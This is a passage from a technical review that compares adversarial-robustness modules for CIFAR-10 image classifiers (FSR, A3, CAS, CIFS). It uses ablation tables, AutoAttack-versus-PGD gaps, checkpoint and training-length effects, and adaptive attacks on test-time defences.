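| Corrected non-robust part only | 46.93% | 44.52% |
| Everything (the full module) | 48.34% | 46.41% |

The split clearly separates more useful features from less useful ones. But the non-robust part alone is still almost three times as accurate as random guessing, and after correction it slightly outperforms a complete, ordinary adversarially trained network, which scores 44.11% under AutoAttack. The two parts must therefore contain much of the same information.

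Kim and colleagues also removed each stage of the module, apparently with retraining, since they explain one of the results by how the Recalibration Net learns. Without separation the network scores 45.47% under AutoAttack, and without recalibration it scores 44.96%. The second of these networks passes on only the robust part, just like the first row of the table, but scores 0.86 points lower. The only difference is that the network in the table had the Recalibration Net during training. The gain over ordinary adversarial training can therefore be divided into steps:

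| Network | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 44.11% | – |
| Trained and tested with separation only | 44.96% | +0.85 |
| Trained with recalibration, tested without it | 45.82% | +0.86 |
| Trained and tested with recalibration | 46.41% | +0.59 |

Correcting the features at test time accounts for only about a quarter of the 2.30-point gain. Another training run could change that share, because the differences between networks are small and Kim and colleagues give a single result for each network.

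These ablations don't include the most obvious way of disabling FSR, which is to pass on the original features without the correction. They also don't show how easily an attacker can mislead the Separation Net, because none of the experiments uses an attack that tries to give damaged activations high robustness scores.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring the features. They compare an attacked image's features with those of clean images and classify it by a vote of its nearest neighbours. With five neighbours, the full module's features give the right class for 70.91% of attacked images, compared with 66.21% for the robust part alone. These percentages are much higher than the network's robust accuracy, probably because the attack targeted the network's prediction and not the neighbours' vote. They show that useful information survives the attack, but not how well a neighbour-based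 classifier would resist an attack aimed at it.

### A3 switched off and reversed

A3 is easy to disable because it only rescales channels. Gonçalves and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained with A3 and tested it with the module attenuating as usual, replaced by a step that changes nothing, and reversed so that it amplifies. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, beside those of a network trained without A3:

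| Attack | Trained without A3 | A3 off | A3 reversed | A3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 85.11 | 84.16 | 84.37 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 57.78 | 56.20 | 62.43 |
| PGD-20 | 49.12 | 51.56 | 50.38 | 58.66 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51 | 48.87 | 47.81 | 57.01 |
| CW | 48.19 | 51.62 | 50.69 | 52.33 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 46.72 | 45.92 | 47.28 |

Under AutoAttack, training with A3 adds 2.44 points even with the module off at test time, and switching it on adds only another 0.56. With the module reversed, which should make predictions worse, the network still scores 1.64 points higher than the one trained without A3. Most of the gain must therefore come from the backbone's weights. The activations support this, since Gonçalves and colleagues found that in a network trained with A3, attacked images produce a distinct group of weak activations before the module rescales anything.

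Under PGD-20, training with A3 also raises measured robust accuracy by 2.44 points, but switching the module on raises it by 7.10. If AutoAttack's figures are close to the true robust accuracies, about 6.5 of those 7.10 points come from the bracketed term in the formula above, an overestimate that appears when the module is on.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree about A3

With A3 on, accuracy is 9.73 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, so PGD-100 must miss an existing adversarial example for at least 9.73% of images. With A3 off, the gap is 2.15 points. The cross-entropy loss that PGD maximises seems to be the problem. With the module on, the Carlini–Wagner attack lowers accuracy 4.68 points further than PGD-100 in only 30 steps, although PGD-100 is the stronger attack with the module off.

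Over-scaled logits, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, are an unlikely cause here. With A3 on, the network's average confidence in its correct predictions under PGD-100 is 60.87%, compared with 80.66% for the network trained without A3. Lower confidence should make the gradient larger.

The way Gonçalves and colleagues train A3 offers a better explanation. The attacked images in training come from a 10-step PGD attack. The ranking loss penalises the network if the attenuated prediction on such an image has a higher cross-entropy than the amplified prediction on the clean image, and it stops once the attenuated prediction has the lower one. Training can satisfy this loss by making the network more robust, but also by making it harder for PGD to find images with a high cross-entropy. Their other ablations, all of which involved retraining, fit this explanation:

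| Version of A3 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| No contrastive loss | 56.38% | 46.70% |
| No ranking loss | 49.03% | 45.41% |
| Ranking loss that never stops | 49.81% | 46.84% |
| Scaling factor without logarithms | 49.56% | 46.85% |
| Hard mask of zeros and ones | 50.10% | 46.83% |

Removing the ranking loss lowers robust accuracy by 7.98 points under PGD-100 and 1.87 under AutoAttack, so the loss seems to add some real robustness. Using a logarithmic scaling factor adds 7.45 points under PGD-100 but 0.43 under AutoAttack, so a designer who compared only PGD results would think this choice mattered a great deal. The results of the two attacks differ by 3.27 points with a hard mask, which designers avoid for fear of gradient masking, and by 9.73 with the smooth one. An attack can therefore still give misleading results when the module is differentiable.

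Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found three reassuring signs. Accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps rises from 1 to 200 and as the perturbation limit rises from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, lowers accuracy less than the white-box parts do. But four of the defences that Jiang and colleagues broke had passed similar checks, and an objective that misleads a 20-step search will probably mislead a 200-step search too. The gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is a clearer warning than any of the three checks.

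They report no attack aimed at the mask, though one would be easy to run. PGD works reasonably well with the module off, so an attacker could make perturbations for that version of the network and try them with the module on. Zimmermann and colleagues propose a test that plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. This test would also suit A3, because only averaging and a linear layer follow the module. If PGD found the planted examples with the module off but missed them with it on, the module would be preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples that exist.

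Other modules produce similar disagreements. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) introduces a module that corrects the mean and standard deviation of a network's features. As intended, the module largely undoes the shift that an attack causes in these statistics. The gain in robustness is "remarkable" under the original Carlini–Wagner attack but "very limited" under AutoAttack. According to the paper, these statistics do not preserve the direction of the features. An attacker could therefore leave the statistics looking normal and still move the features towards the wrong class.

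### AutoAttack results from four papers

AutoAttack should be the best common measure, since four papers have used it on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. They still disagree about whether CAS and CIFS help:

| Source | Training epochs | AT | CAS | CIFS | FSR | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, best checkpoint | 200 | 46.58% | 47.40% | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, last checkpoint | 200 | 41.90% | 44.74% | – | – | – |
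| Yan and colleagues, last checkpoint | 120 | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% | – |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 100 | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 45.92% | 47.28% |

CAS, CIFS and FSR each show their largest gain in the paper that introduced them. CAS changes accuracy by +2.84 points at the last checkpoint in its own paper and by −1.30, +0.12 and −0.88 in the others. CIFS changes it by +2.20 in its own paper and by −0.17 and −0.63 in the others. FSR keeps more of its gain, which falls from +2.30 to +1.64. No other paper in this group has re-tested A3 yet.

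#### Checkpoints and training length

The length of training explains part of the disagreement. All four teams reduced the learning rate for the last time at epoch 90, after which adversarially trained networks tend to overfit and lose robustness. Bai and colleagues trained for another 110 epochs, Yan and colleagues for 30, and the other two teams for 10. The plain network's accuracy is higher in the shorter runs, rising from 41.90% to 44.28%. A module that slows overfitting will therefore look best in the longest run. At the best checkpoint, where overfitting matters least, the gain from CAS shrinks from 2.84 points to 0.82.

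CIFS shows the same effect more strongly under PGD-100. At the last epoch it leads the plain ResNet-18 by about 4 points, but at each network's best epoch it leads by only 0.29 points (49.76% against 49.47%). On the larger WideResNet-28-10, CIFS leads by 4.43 points at the last epoch and trails by 2.14 at the best. Stopping the plain network early therefore gives nearly all the benefit of CIFS on the smaller network and more than its benefit on the larger one. An ablation that compares only last checkpoints can't distinguish a module that makes a network more robust from one that keeps it from getting worse as training continues.

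#### Attacks, samples and retrained networks

Yan and colleagues used only Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. Leaving out attacks can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, but the effect may differ between networks. With 2,000 images, an accuracy near 44% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. CAS reduced the number of correctly classified images by 26, and CIFS increased it by 44. These differences are more reliable than that margin suggests because the networks were tested on the same images, but they are still small.

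The networks also differ. CAS raises accuracy on clean images by 2.52 points in its own paper but lowers it by 2.59 points in the tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, even though they used the official code and recommended settings. Their CAS networks may therefore be poor examples of the method. But across all 18 combinations of two backbones, three datasets and three adversarial training methods, both CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. FSR raised it in 14 of the combinations, and A3 raised it in all 18.

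The evidence gives little reason to think that CAS adds robustness. Most of the evidence for CIFS comes from its designers' own tests at the last epoch. FSR and A3 have better support, with gains of roughly 2 to 3 points on this benchmark.

### What AutoAttack leaves open

AutoAttack normally uses only the network's final class scores and tries to change which class scores highest, so a standard run doesn't use the module's loss. None of the four papers states whether its AutoAttack runs on CAS or CIFS included that loss.

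For their main PGD tests on CAS, Bai and colleagues used the joint loss, and Yan and colleagues tried several weightings of it. Kim and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues don't say which loss they used, but PGD-20 reduced CAS's accuracy to 50.42% and 50.02% respectively. Both teams probably included the module's loss, perhaps through the official code, because accuracy was still 88.45% when Yan and colleagues attacked the final layer alone.

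The result of 42.70% for CAS under AutoAttack is puzzling for the same reason. If the attack used only the final scores, Auto-PGD succeeded where PGD-100 had failed on the same kind of network. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the attack, so it may take steps large enough to change the module's prediction. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), FAB, another part of AutoAttack, resists gradient masking because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits or on a chosen step size. But Yan and colleagues left FAB out, so either Auto-PGD overcame the masking or they gave Auto-PGD the module's loss.

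A module-directed attack is still needed when the AutoAttack result is low. The two may break different images, so the evaluator should combine their results image by image. When Kim and colleagues tested CAS, the strongest single attack in their ensemble left 49.91% of images correctly classified, but only 46.46% stayed correctly classified under all of the attacks. Combining the attacks in the same way lowered the plain network's accuracy by just 0.86 points.

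An evaluator can also run AutoAttack on the module's scores. The standard program stops attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds, so here it would stop when the module's guess became wrong, even if the final prediction was still right. The evaluator needs to change the program to check the final prediction instead and continue until that is wrong.

### Defences added to a finished network

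Ablations are simpler for test-time defences, which designers add to an already trained network. Switching such a defence off restores exactly the original network, called the static base model, so the comparison doesn't depend on retraining or the choice of checkpoint. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) made this comparison for a range of defences that run an optimisation on each input. None significantly improved on static defences, and some weakened the base model while increasing the computation for each image.

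A defence can make a robust base model worse by changing predictions that were already correct. Kulkarni and Weng, who followed the 2022 paper's advice on evaluation, note that test-time defences tend to misclassify images close to the decision boundary. An attack that brings an image close to the boundary without crossing it has failed against the base model, but the defence may then push the image across. They therefore consider their ensemble of adaptive attacks stronger than AutoAttack against such defences. For example, their own method without added noise showed a gain under AutoAttack that disappeared under the ensemble.

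They also repeated the comparison with base models produced by several kinds of adversarial training. This is useful because a defence may improve a weak base model without improving a strong one.

Some later attacks target the switch that controls a defence. *ATAC* (2025) corrects the internal features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence makes altered copies of each image and measures how consistently they shift the features. It applies the correction only if the consistency exceeds a threshold. One of the paper's two adaptive attacks, called Lure, makes the shifts consistent so that the correction switches on, while maximising the loss of the complete system. The paper compares accuracy under Lure with accuracy under ordinary PGD, which shows how much an attack gains from knowing about the switch. A similar attack on A3 would try to control the mask and change the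 final prediction at the same time.
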